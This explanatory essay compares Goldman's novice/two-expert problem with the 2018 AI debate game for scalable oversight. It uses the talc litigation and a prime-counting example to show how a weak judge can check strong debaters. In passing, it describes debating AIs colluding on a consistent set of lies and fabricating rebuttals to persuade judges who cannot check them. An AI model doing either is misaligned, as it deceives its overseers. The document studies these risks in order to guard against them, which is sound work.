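# Goldman's novice and two experts, compared with the AI debate game

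## What problem do Goldman's novice and the judge of an AI debate share?

In the novice/two-expert problem, a layperson hears two specialists contradict each other on a matter he cannot assess and has to decide which of them to trust. The problem belongs to epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief. The philosopher Alvin Goldman named it in *Experts* (2001) and listed the kinds of evidence the layperson might use.

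AI debate is a training method that three researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human judge who knows less than they do, and the judge decides which one won. The researchers hoped that telling the truth would be the best way to win. Like Goldman's novice, the judge has to use arguments he cannot fully check to reach an answer he has good reason to believe.

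The talcum powder cases in American courts show the human version of this problem. Knauth (2026) reports in *US judge casts doubt on 69,000 cases alleging J&J talc caused cancer* that about 69,000 people claim in federal court that Johnson & Johnson's talc products caused ovarian cancer. The company denies it, and part of the dispute is whether the powder contained asbestos. William Longo, a materials scientist who testifies for plaintiffs, found asbestos in 71% of the Baby Powder samples he tested, according to Legal Newsline, a legal news outlet with a pro-business outlook. In a trial that Legal Newsline also covered, the mineralogist Matthew Sanchez testified for the company that his laboratory had found no asbestos in the company's modern production.

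A juror cannot tell by looking whether talc contains asbestos. Analysts search it under an electron microscope for long, thin particles. Talc flakes lying on their sides can resemble asbestos, Legal Newsline reported, and a mineral such as tremolite counts as asbestos or not depending on the shape of the particle. Juries have split. In December 2025 a Los Angeles jury awarded two women $40 million, according to LexisNexis' *Johnson & Johnson Talcum Powder Cases*. *J&J Notches Defense Win At Key Cosmetic Talc Bellwether Trial* (Siegel, 2026) reported that in June 2026 another jury, before the same judge, found for the company, and that ten of its twelve members agreed the products never contained asbestos. The two cases involved different women, so the verdicts do not strictly contradict each other, though Siegel described the second trial as essentially a rematch.

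Courts do screen the experts beforehand. Freda Wolfson, a retired judge who advises the federal court, stressed that she was assessing whether the experts' methods were reliable enough to put before a jury, not whether their conclusions were right, according to Telegraph India's *Experts can testify about suspected Johnson & Johnson talc products' cancer link*. Legal Newsline's *Judge urges talc MDL court to reject key expert's testing* reports that in July 2026 she recommended excluding Longo's light-microscope test but declined to disqualify his electron-microscope results. Testimony that passes the screening still goes to jurors who have never done the work.

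Suppose that two AI systems replace the experts. Each has the microscope images, the chemical readings and the whole literature on asbestos testing. One says that a given bottle contained asbestos and the other says that it did not. They exchange short statements in front of a person who has never used an electron microscope, and he then names a winner. He is in the same position as the juror, and if the systems know more than any human specialist, calling in a specialist would not help him.

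### The novice and his two experts

Goldman asks whether a novice can have good grounds for trusting one of two rival experts more than the other while he remains a novice. A juror might study mineralogy for ten years and then settle the question himself, but Goldman assumes that the juror lacks the time, money or ability to do this before he has to decide. Otherwise the case would become what Goldman calls the expert/expert problem, in which one specialist assesses another by comparing her claims with his own opinions. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none that he trusts enough to use. Goldman calls the field the E-domain, short for domain of expertise. In the talc cases, it covers what the powder contained and how to find that out.

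A general readiness to believe people does not help the novice. Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that a hearer has some reason to accept whatever a speaker asserts unless something counts against it. When two speakers contradict each other, that principle supports both, and the novice cannot believe both. He has to learn something about the speakers, or about what other people think. Goldman compares him to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses to a crime. Even with no idea who did it, the juror can find out whether each witness was there and how good her eyesight is. Goldman asks whether anything similar works when a speaker claims to know a science rather than to have seen an event.

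Goldman's definition of an expert shows the difficulty, because it depends on truth rather than reputation. An expert in a domain has more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. She must also have a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms, since being slightly less wrong than an ignorant public is not expertise. And she must be able to use what she knows to answer new questions correctly. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, for someone who has mastered the evidence and the state of opinion but is largely wrong about the answers.

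To tell whether a speaker meets the stronger definition, the novice would have to know which of her beliefs are true, and he doesn't. So he faces what Goldman calls two *putative* experts. Either may be a fraud, or a real expert who is wrong about this one question.

Thomas Grundmann criticizes this definition in *Experts* (a later handbook chapter, not Goldman's article). He describes a man named Max who can't do advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who immediately answers whatever he asks. Max ends up with far more true mathematical beliefs than most people, but he is still not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore defines an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people, reasons from it better, and is competent enough as a result. He seems right about Max, but his definition does little to help the novice. Grundmann grants that a layperson can find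 out fairly easily whether someone has the field's evidence and uses its methods, but it is still harder to find out whether her judgments are reliable.

### What the novice can check

A novice can check some of what an expert says. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot establish from his own knowledge whether it is true. An *exoteric* statement lies outside the field, and the novice may be able to check it, at once or later. For a juror, the statement that a certain particle is tremolite asbestos and not a talc flake seen edge-on is esoteric. Statements about a witness's earnings are exoteric. Sanchez said that his company billed $500 an hour for his courtroom testimony, and Longo has testified to making around $30 million, mostly from work for plaintiffs.

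Goldman expects esoteric statements to make up a large part of any expert's argument. The novice is also badly placed to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, even if he accepts the evidence. The opposing expert will commonly dispute that support as well.

Goldman calls a statement semantically esoteric if the novice does not understand it, usually because it contains technical words he has never learned, and epistemically esoteric if he understands it but has no way to check it. The talc trials contain both kinds, somewhat mixed together. *Ex-FDA Chief Says J&J Atty 'Spinning' Asbestos Definition* (Clough, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a former commissioner of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration accused a Johnson & Johnson lawyer of "spinning" the definition of asbestos to confuse the jury. A juror who does not know what the word covers cannot assess the claim that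 the powder contained asbestos. A clear definition would let him understand the claim, but he would still be unable to tell whether it was true.

Whether a statement is esoteric or exoteric also depends on where and when the novice is. Goldman's example is a forecast of an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. The forecast was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, but anyone outside in Santa Fe that day will be able to check it by looking up.

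Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might draw on, and he does not claim that the list is complete:

- **Arguments:** what the two experts offer for their own views and against each other's, including any sign of what Goldman calls dialectical superiority, meaning that one of them does better in the exchange of evidence and rebuttals.
- **Agreement:** how many other putative experts take each side.
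- **Appraisals:** what third parties think of each expert's competence, including the credentials they have granted her.
- **Interests and biases:** what might distort an expert's view of the question, or give her a reason to lie.
- **Track records:** how often each expert has been right before.

### The debate game

Developers often train an AI system by having people judge which of its behaviors are better, and the system learns to produce more of those. This method fails when a task is too complicated for people to tell good work from bad, and researchers designed the debate game for such tasks. Researchers now call the wider problem *scalable oversight*, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines as supervising AI systems more intelligent than humans. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) frames it in terms close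 to Goldman's, as the question of how people can supervise and verify an AI system's output when the system has knowledge beyond their expertise.

The 2018 game has five steps.

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
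5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and each debater tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

Over many rounds, the fifth step turns the game into a training method in which a single system can play both sides and learn from its wins and losses, as programs have learned to play Go. The second step distinguishes the game from a trial, where each side brings a witness to support its case. In the original game, a debater never has to defend an answer it believes is false.

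Later experiments often drop that freedom. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tests debates in which two large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) argue for opposite answers before a weaker model. It compares them with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for one answer. Grundmann similarly distinguishes recognizing a genuine human expert among impostors from choosing the better of two experts who disagree. The judge's task in consultancy is close to the first of these, while the judge of a debate faces the second, with the advantage that each speaker has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

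The debate game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. If one debater has a 70% chance of winning and the other 30%, a statement that raises the first to 80% must lower the second to 20%, so neither gains by covering for the other. The designers considered rewarding both debaters whenever both seemed honest but decided against it, because two systems could then agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

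*Optimal play* means that each debater always makes the move that is best against the strongest possible reply. For example, a debater might describe a suspicious particle as a talc flake on its edge, and its opponent could reply that the particle contains calcium, which is part of tremolite but not of talc. If that reply would persuade the judge, the description is a bad move, even though a weaker opponent might miss the calcium. No practical system plays optimally, so results that assume optimal play describe an ideal.

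The third term, *polynomial time*, describes how much work the judge can do. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. If the power is two, a question of length 100 takes on the order of 10,000 steps, and a question twice as long takes four times as many. By contrast, a search through every combination of 100 yes-or-no choices has to cover about 10<sup>30</sup> cases, and that number doubles with each further choice. Computer scientists treat polynomial growth as feasible and repeated doubling as hopeless. The designers proved that, under optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle every question in a class called PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe reaches far beyond what such a judge could settle alone.

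### How the parts correspond

| | Goldman's problem | The debate game |
|---|---|---|
| Listener | A novice who cannot use opinions of his own in the field | A judge, human or machine, who is weaker than the debaters |
| Speakers | Two putative experts | Two AI debaters |
| What they offer | Arguments and rebuttals, in large part esoteric | Short statements in turn, many of which the judge cannot check alone |
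| What the listener does | Gives one expert more credence than the other | Names one debater the winner |

This matching is an inference from the two sets of definitions, and published work does not seem to discuss it at length. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) uses a similar term, "non-expert judge", where Goldman uses "novice". The game's designers compared it to legal argument, in which specialists explain technical matters to judges and juries who do not know the field. The match is weakest in the first row, because Goldman's novice by definition sets aside any opinions he has in the field, whereas a debate judge may start with firm ones.

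Goldman's novice doesn't choose the speakers or set the rules, and he can use only the evidence the encounter gives him. The designer of a debate game decides how long the statements are, who speaks first, what earns a reward and what the judge should penalize. She can also make the debaters equally capable by using the same system for both, and she can change the rules if a certain kind of misleading argument keeps winning.

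The other difference is in what the listener has to decide. Goldman's novice has to decide which expert to trust, while the judge of a debate has to decide a single question. These tasks are similar, because the novice needs to trust an expert only on the question at hand. But the novice may choose by working out which speaker has more expertise, and the judge can't do this when both debaters are copies of one system, because their expertise is the same.

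## What is dialectical superiority, and when is it evidence of expertise?

A novice who can't check what two experts say can still watch how they argue. Goldman thinks this can sometimes show the novice which expert knows more, and he calls the sign to look for "dialectical superiority". To use it, the novice has to hear the arguments. But experts often state a conclusion without defending it, or defend it in a journal the novice never sees, and a newspaper report may leave out most of the reasoning. A juror is better placed because he hears the whole exchange.

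### Direct and indirect justification

According to Goldman, an argument can give a hearer good reason to believe its conclusion in two ways. One is *direct argumentative justification*, in which the hearer has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion. A juror in a talc trial could have this kind of justification if he knew how to read the microscope images and saw for himself that a particle had the shape and chemistry of asbestos. Even if a witness had pointed out the particle, he would not have to take her word for what it was.

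Goldman thinks a novice will find it hard to judge the arguments of experts who disagree, because so many of the premises are esoteric. The novice will struggle to justify even a slight preference for one expert's conclusion.

Grundmann is harsher about laypeople who side with whoever sounds more convincing. He argues that they often don't know what to think about a specialized claim, and that when they do react to it, their reaction is no guide to the truth, since true scientific theories often strike them as completely counterintuitive. He adds that laypeople should defer to experts, and so should not weigh experts' claims against their own reasons. This last point seems too quick when two experts disagree, because the novice can't defer to both and needs some way to choose between them.

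In *indirect argumentative justification*, the novice notices that one expert argued better, infers that she has more expertise, and concludes that she is probably right. He may learn nothing about talc in the process. Goldman describes this as an inference to the best explanation, meaning that the novice accepts the hypothesis that best accounts for what he has observed. A mineralogist may use the same kind of inference to decide that tremolite best explains a chemical reading, but she is drawing a conclusion about the powder rather than about the experts.

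### Is a layperson's trust blind?

The distinction gives Goldman an answer to the philosopher John Hardwig, whose *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) examined how an appeal to intellectual authority can justify a belief. Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburetor needed rebuilding. He argued that people should not give up such beliefs, because someone who insisted on working everything out for himself would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than he could have taken from experts.

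Hardwig nonetheless called the layperson's trust blind, though Goldman notes that he began a 1991 paper by calling it "at least partially blind" before dropping the qualification. Hardwig allowed that a person can gain knowledge by trusting an expert. But blind trust sounds like trust without good reasons, and Goldman objects that a person who trusts in this way would not be rationally justified, even if he gained knowledge. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, takes Hardwig to mean, in effect, that people who trust the right experts gain knowledge but are lucky to have trusted the right ones.

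Goldman agrees that a novice usually lacks the expert's own reasons (R) and doesn't know most of the objections that specialists might raise or the answers to them. But Goldman replies that the novice can have different reasons (R*) for believing that the expert has good reasons, or that her reasons are better than her opponent's. The novice has to hear some of her premises to judge her performance, but he need not be justified in believing them.

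One of Goldman's simpler examples makes this plausible. Someone in the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, which the listener understands but has never considered. It matters a great deal whether the speaker is a mathematics professor the listener knows or a nine-year-old child. The listener may be unable to prove the proposition in either case, but he has far better reason to think that the professor could.

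Goldman says only that a novice can sometimes have such reasons. Some later philosophers go further and hold that a good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim is itself evidence for that claim. Either way, someone who rejects Hardwig's view has to explain where a novice could find R* when two seemingly qualified experts contradict each other.

### The expert who never answers

In Goldman's example, two experts, A and B, debate in front of a novice. Whenever B offers evidence for her conclusion, A presents what looks like a rebuttal, or some other consideration that would undermine the evidence. When A offers evidence for her own conclusion, B never manages to rebut it. The novice can't tell whether A's rebuttals or evidence are true, or how strongly her evidence supports her conclusion.

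The debate therefore gives the novice no direct justification for believing A. But A is doing better in what Goldman calls formal dialectical terms, and he suggests that the novice may reasonably take this as a non-conclusive sign that A has more expertise on the question. A may have more information, a better method of using it, or both.

The novice needs two inferences to get from the debate to a belief about talc. He infers from A's performance that she has more expertise than B, and from her greater expertise that her conclusion is more likely to be true. Either inference can fail on its own. A may have won because she had rehearsed and B had not, in which case the debate is weak evidence of what either of them knows. Or A may be the better mineralogist and still be wrong about this bottle, since even the best experts have some false beliefs.

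Goldman himself worries about inferring expertise from performance. He says that dialectical superiority is more than greater debating skill, and he gives the example to show what he means. He then mentions some further signs, which he calls far more tenuous. If A answers quickly and smoothly, she may have met B's points before and worked out her replies, while a slower B may have less command of the material. But polish can also make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses seem better informed than they are. Goldman concludes that the proper use of indirect argumentative justification is "a very delicate matter".

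In a footnote, Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who wrote in 1998 about how novices judge an expert by her *demeanor*, or how she comes across. Brewer pointed out that demeanor is especially untrustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it. The examples in the footnote are the sophists, who taught rhetoric for a fee in ancient Greece, and adversarial legal systems, in which each side picks and prepares its own witnesses. A lawyer who can choose among ten qualified mineralogists has good reason to hire the one juries like best, and the jury never sees the other nine.

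This warning is mostly about style, and Goldman's main example doesn't depend on style. A could mumble throughout the debate and still reply to everything. The novice only has to notice that she replied and B did not. But replies may be as easy to acquire without expertise as a confident voice, and if so the example faces the same difficulty.

### A worked illustration

Suppose, for illustration, that the novice starts with even odds on which expert is better. He then watches A rebut everything while B rebuts nothing. If A is the better expert, the probability of such a one-sided record is 0.6, and if she is the worse one, it is 0.1. The record is six times as likely if A is better, so his even odds become 6 to 1. He should now think that A is the better expert with a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

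He still has to get from expertise to truth. Suppose that exactly one of the two claims is true, and that the better expert is right in 80% of disputes. A's claim is true if she is the better expert and is right, or if she is the worse expert and happens to be right anyway:

(6/7 × 0.8) + (1/7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.71

Her claim is about 71% likely. The novice has learned something, though less than such a lopsided debate might have led him to think.

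Now suppose that A has had coaching and can invent a plausible rebuttal to most arguments. She would then have a 0.5 probability of producing the same record even if she were the worse expert. The ratio drops from 6 to 1.2, and her claim is only about 53% likely to be true, even though the novice has watched exactly the same debate.

| Probability of the record if A is the worse expert | Ratio (0.6 divided by that probability) | Probability that A is the better expert | Probability that A's claim is true |
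|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 86% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 67% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 40% | 44% |

In the last row, A is more likely to win every exchange if she is the worse expert. This could happen if real experts admit what they don't know and impostors never do. The novice should then believe the loser. Coaching might also raise the 0.6, but only the ratio of the two probabilities matters.

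Even if the novice were certain that A was the better expert, A's claim would be only 80% likely to be true, because the better expert is right in 80% of disputes. If the experts were closer in ability, and the better one were right in only 60% of disputes, the 71% in the top row would fall to 57%.

The novice also doesn't know which row he is in. To find out, he would need to know how easily a poor expert could make up convincing rebuttals in this field, which is hard to judge from outside it. If he thinks 0.1 and 0.5 are equally plausible, he should use their average, 0.3, which leaves him at 60%.

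The calculation treats the debate as evidence only about the experts. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, a one-sided record would also give the novice evidence about the claim, even when the experts are equally good. He would then be entitled to more confidence than the table gives him. But he would need some reason to think that true claims are easier to defend to a listener who can't check them.

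### Can a quack do as well?

In Plato's *Charmides*, as Goldman recounts, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one. Grundmann doubts that watching them argue would help much. He says laypeople can see who raises objections, who answers them and who does it faster, but a quack might do as well as a real expert on all of these, or better. The quack would do badly if only good objections and correct answers counted, but Grundmann doubts that a layperson could judge which ones those are without already being an expert.

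This is a serious objection, but Grundmann takes it too far when he doubts that dialectical competence has any substantial weight. He also says that Goldman considers it reasonably reliable, but Goldman never goes that far and calls the sign non-conclusive and delicate to use. A sign can carry weight even if quacks sometimes show it, as long as they show it less often than experts do. In the second row of the table, a worse expert produces the one-sided record half as often as a better one, and the novice still moves from 50% to 60%. The evidence is worthless only if quacks do just as well as experts, and misleading if they do better. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to do better whenever the real experts are not skilled debaters themselves.

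Legal scholars have a similar dispute. Ribeiro's *No Need to Toss a Coin* describes sceptics who argue that people without scientific training can never justifiably conclude which of two conflicting experts is right, because they lack the basic capacity to judge. On the illustrative figures, the sceptics would be right about this kind of evidence when the ratio is 1. When it is higher, a novice who understands none of the science still does somewhat better than a coin toss.

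The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has applied this kind of test to the dispute over climate change. According to Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, she argued in 2011 that laypeople with internet access and basic research skills can reliably assess whom to believe. They can find out, for example, that those who deny human-caused warming evade peer review and show "dialogic irrationality" (roughly, they don't engage properly with their critics). A failure to answer critics over many years of public argument is harder to blame on nerves or a poor performance in court. But the test works only against people who don't answer their critics, which a determined opponent can learn to do.

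The novice may also misjudge which expert has rebutted the other. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo criticize philosophers who follow Goldman for assuming that novices are competent and unbiased. They cite a review by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who found that people more readily accept messages that fit what they already believe, though strong arguments can also persuade them of conclusions they find challenging. A juror who already dislikes Johnson & Johnson might mistake an evasive answer from the plaintiff's expert for a rebuttal and dismiss a real rebuttal from the company's expert as evasive. His record of the debate would then be one-sided partly because of his own bias.

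A novice who learns little from the debate might instead count how many experts take each side. Goldman distrusts this unless the experts formed their opinions independently. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this distrust is not true in general, and gives a qualified defense of going by the numbers. If he is right, the novice has a better alternative to judging the debate, but this doesn't change how strong dialectical superiority is as evidence.

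### Fabricated rebuttals

Goldman describes A as presenting an "ostensible" rebuttal each time. His example depends on that word, because a novice who can't assess a rebuttal can only notice that A has given one. In a talc trial, for example, the plaintiff's expert might say that a particle can't be talc because it contains calcium. The company's expert replies that the calcium came from the glue used to mount the sample. That reply could defeat the argument or be nonsense, depending on what the glue contains and how the laboratory prepared the sample. The juror knows neither, so he counts this relevant, confident technical answer as a rebuttal whether or not it is true.

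The novice can wait to see how the plaintiff's expert responds to the reply. She can assess it even though he can't, so if she has no answer, that suggests the reply was a good one. This is probably the best defense of Goldman's example, because it lets the novice use each expert as a check on the other. If she conceded the point, that would be even stronger evidence. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that an expert's change of mind can add weight to her testimony when it seems to rest on evidence and she shows no sign of bias. One of his examples is the physicist Richard Muller, a former climate skeptic who came to accept that humans are the main cause of warming. An expert who concedes a point during a debate also changes her mind, though on a smaller scale.

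Silence is harder to interpret than a concession. The plaintiff's expert may say nothing because the reply defeats her argument, or because it is so strange that she never prepared for it. Or she may need a week in the laboratory to show that it is false. If she is honest, she may say that she doesn't know, and the juror may count that as a failure to answer.

A longer debate would not necessarily help, because one speaker's rebuttals are not independent evidence of expertise. A speaker who can make up one plausible rebuttal can probably make up ten, so the later ones add much less evidence than the first. Her opponent may also need far longer to refute each rebuttal than she needed to invent it.

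The novice does better when a rebuttal contains something exoteric, meaning a claim he can check himself. If the company's expert says that page 12 of the laboratory report lists calcium among the ingredients of the glue, the juror can turn to page 12. If calcium isn't listed there, he has good reason to distrust her other answers. But an expert who is making things up has reason to avoid citing page numbers, and Goldman's novice cannot make her cite any.

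## How can a weak judge reach the right answer by watching two stronger debaters?

The designer of a debate game can make the debaters say things the judge can check, whereas Goldman's novice has no such control over the experts. The theorem in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) relies on rules that make the debaters narrow their dispute until they disagree about something small enough for the judge to check.

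In the proof, the judge *H* is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, while the two debaters, Alice and Bob, have unlimited computing power. Alice argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question *q* is "yes", and Bob argues that it is "no". The judge outputs *H* = 1 if Alice wins and *H* = 0 if Bob wins.

### What each extra turn adds

Without debaters, the judge can answer only the questions it can work out alone. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. One example is whether a number such as 15 is prime, which is feasible to test even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

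Now let Alice make one statement, *x*. *NP* is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number has a 300-digit factor. Nobody knows a fast way to find one, but if Alice names a factor, the judge only has to divide. The answer is "yes" exactly when

∃*x*: *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

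where ∃ means "there is". Irving and colleagues compare this to training a robot to do a backflip. A person may be unable to show the robot how, but can still tell whether it did one.

One statement is not enough when Alice claims that something is the best of its kind. In an example from the same paper, someone asks where to go on vacation and Alice says Alaska. The judge can compare any two destinations, but can't go through them all. So Bob gets a reply, *y*. If there is a better destination he will name it, and Alice can win only by starting with the best one. The condition for "yes" is now

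∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

or "there is a claim such that for every reply, the judge sides with Alice". The class of questions with this form is Σ<sub>2</sub>P.

Replies can have flaws too. Suppose Alice tells a traveler to go to Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who ruled as soon as he felt sure might have chosen Bali without thinking of the passport, or Alaska without knowing about the faster service. The debate should therefore stop only when the losing side has nothing to say that would change the judge's mind.

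Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Any fixed number of turns gives one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate gives *PSPACE*, the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play leads to the right answer. The common belief that PSPACE is larger than P is still unproven.

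### Counting primes

Counting can take little memory but a great deal of time. To count the primes below 2<sup>100</sup> one by one, a program has to store only the number it is testing and the total so far, but it has to test about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would still take roughly 2<sup>50</sup> steps, or about a million billion, but they describe a debate over the count that needs only about 100 rounds.

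The same debate works with small numbers. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice says there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two numbers add up to her total. Bob then challenges one half, and Alice has to divide that half in the same way.

| Round | Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Half that Bob challenges | True count in that half |
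|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 below 8, 3 from 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 from 8 to 11, 2 from 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 from 12 to 13, 1 from 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 | 0 |

Alice has now committed herself to the claim that 15 is prime. After doing four additions and testing one number, the judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins.

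Alice could not have escaped by splitting her total differently. If both halves were correct, their sum would be correct too, so a wrong total always leaves at least one wrong half. If she had claimed five primes below 8 and two from 8 to 15, Bob would have challenged the first half instead. Wherever she puts the extra prime, Bob can keep challenging the wrong part until only a single number is in dispute.

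If Alice says six, she can give the true count at every split. Bob's four challenges can take the debate to any of the 16 numbers, but her claim about that number will be true. Suppose he heads for 15 again. She says that there are two primes from 8 to 15, one from 12 to 15 and none from 14 to 15, and that 15 is not prime. The judge agrees with her. No other series of challenges does better for Bob, so Alice's best opening move is to tell the truth.

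Doubling the range to 32 adds one round, because the first challenge cuts it back to 16 numbers, so a range of 2<sup>100</sup> needs only 100 rounds. However, the debaters still have to do the work that the judge avoids, because they need to know the right count for every half that comes up.

In Goldman's terms, the rules turn a dispute about an esoteric statement into one about an exoteric statement. A judge who can test whether one number is prime, but can't count all the primes in the range, can check the claim that 15 is prime (exoteric) but not the total (esoteric).

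*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same narrowing outside mathematics. One AI system submits a large change to a computer program, and a second looks for faults in it. The second claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the second disputes one step, which uses a software library. The first points to the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented. A person can quickly check which version is running, even if they could never have reviewed the whole change.

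### Why the method covers all of PSPACE

The general proof has two parts. First, one can rewrite any PSPACE question as a chain of alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses, ending in a polynomial-time check. Second, Alice and Bob work through that chain in the debate, with Alice making the "there is" choices and Bob the "for every" choices. Irving and colleagues take the first part from a textbook. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved it in *Alternation* (1981) by a method much like the halving in the prime count.

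Suppose a program can answer the question using 100 bits of memory, which can be in 2<sup>100</sup> different states. If the program returned to an earlier state, it would repeat itself forever, so if it finishes, it does so within 2<sup>100</sup> steps. The judge cannot run it for that long, so Alice says what the memory contains at the end of the run, including the answer "yes", and halfway through. Bob picks the half he disputes. Alice then says what the memory contains halfway through that half, and so on. After 100 rounds they are arguing about one step, and the judge can check whether the program would go from the first state to the second.

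If the program answers "yes", Alice can report the memory's true contents at each midpoint, and Bob will never find a false half. If the program answers "no", her account of the whole run is false. Whatever she says about the midpoint, at least one half is then false, and Bob can keep choosing a false half until he reaches a single step that the program would not take. So under optimal play, Alice wins exactly when the right answer is "yes".

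PSPACE is also the upper limit for debates of this kind. Chandra and colleagues showed that a program can work out which side would win by exploring the possible debates one branch at a time. It has to store only its current position, so it needs little memory even when the number of branches is enormous.

### One path through the tree

The possible debates on a question form a tree that branches wherever a debater has a choice. The full reason for the right answer may involve every branch, but the judge sees only one path. In the prime-counting example, he tests 15 and never finds out whether 11 is prime.

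Each debater can be thought of as having a complete plan, with a reply ready for anything the other might say. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, point out that two such plans, one for each side, together fix exactly one path. If the right answer is "yes", Alice has a plan that wins whatever her opponent does, and if it is "no", Bob has one. As long as the debater with a winning plan follows it, that single path gives the same result as searching the whole tree.

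The judge can draw a conclusion about the total from this path only if he can rule out mistakes by both debaters. When he finds that 15 is not prime, he learns that Alice has said something false, but her total could still be right. She might have correctly said six and then mistakenly put both of the primes from 8 to 15 in the range from 12 to 15. Bob could then have led her to the same false claim about 15. Bob can also make a mistake. If Alice says seven and he challenges the half below 8, where her count of four is correct, she can win with a false total.

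Irving and colleagues also illustrate this with the board game Go. A beginner cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, which plays Go far better than people do, is a good one. But he can have a second copy of the program reply to the move and let the two copies play to the end of the game. Then he only has to count the score. One game between strong players is evidence about which opening move was better, even if the beginner understood few of the moves.

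Because the debate follows one path, a debater who changes her argument loses. If Alice proposes Alaska, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice then switches to Hawaii, Bob should win because Bali was enough to defeat Alaska. People in an ordinary conversation would welcome the new idea. Irving and colleagues accept that this rule is unnatural, but they are interested in debaters who have found their best arguments before they start.

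### Earlier games with competing provers

The mathematics is decades older than its use in AI. Chandra and colleagues wrote about *alternating* machines, which have two kinds of branch. At one kind, the machine accepts if at least one continuation succeeds, and at the other, only if they all do. These branches correspond to Alice's and Bob's turns. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, calls the same arrangement a debate system and traces the PSPACE theorem to papers from 1976 and 1981. Irving and colleagues connected this mathematics with the training of AI systems.

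Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990), in *The Noisy Oracle Problem*, came closer to Goldman's novice. They imagined a judge with little time who hears two lawyers, one truthful and one trying to fool him, without knowing which is which. Suppose the judge wants to know which side can force a win in some game. He asks both lawyers, and if they disagree, he has them play the game against each other, with each lawyer taking the side he named. The truthful lawyer has named the winning side and knows how to play it, so he wins. When there are more than two lawyers, the judge has two who disagree play each other, dismisses the loser and repeats this until the rest agree.

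Later work changed what the judge and the provers could see. Condon and colleagues found that a judge who reads only a few randomly chosen bits of a debate can usually still tell who won, if the debaters use a suitable format. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian (1997) studied provers who cannot see each other's exchanges with the judge. Gutoski and Watrous (2004) report in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* that one turn each is enough for PSPACE if the two provers take their turns in parallel. With polynomially many turns, the judge can settle every question in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and may be larger. In the AI debate game, by contrast, each debater sees what the other says.

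Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum put the idea to practical use in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). A client with a weak computer sends a long calculation to several servers that it does not trust. If the servers give different answers, it questions them until it can tell which answer is right. The method works as long as at least one server is honest. In one version, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the length of the calculation, as in the prime count, where doubling the range adds one round. The researchers built a prototype for Windows programs and tried it on commercial cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that an application now uses one of their protocols to give competing, self-interested provers a reason to be truthful.

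Refereed delegation depends heavily on the guarantee that at least one server is honest. If every server returned the same false answer, the client would have no disagreement to investigate and would accept it. Goldman's novice has no such guarantee, since both of his experts may be frauds, and no one can give a juror that guarantee either.

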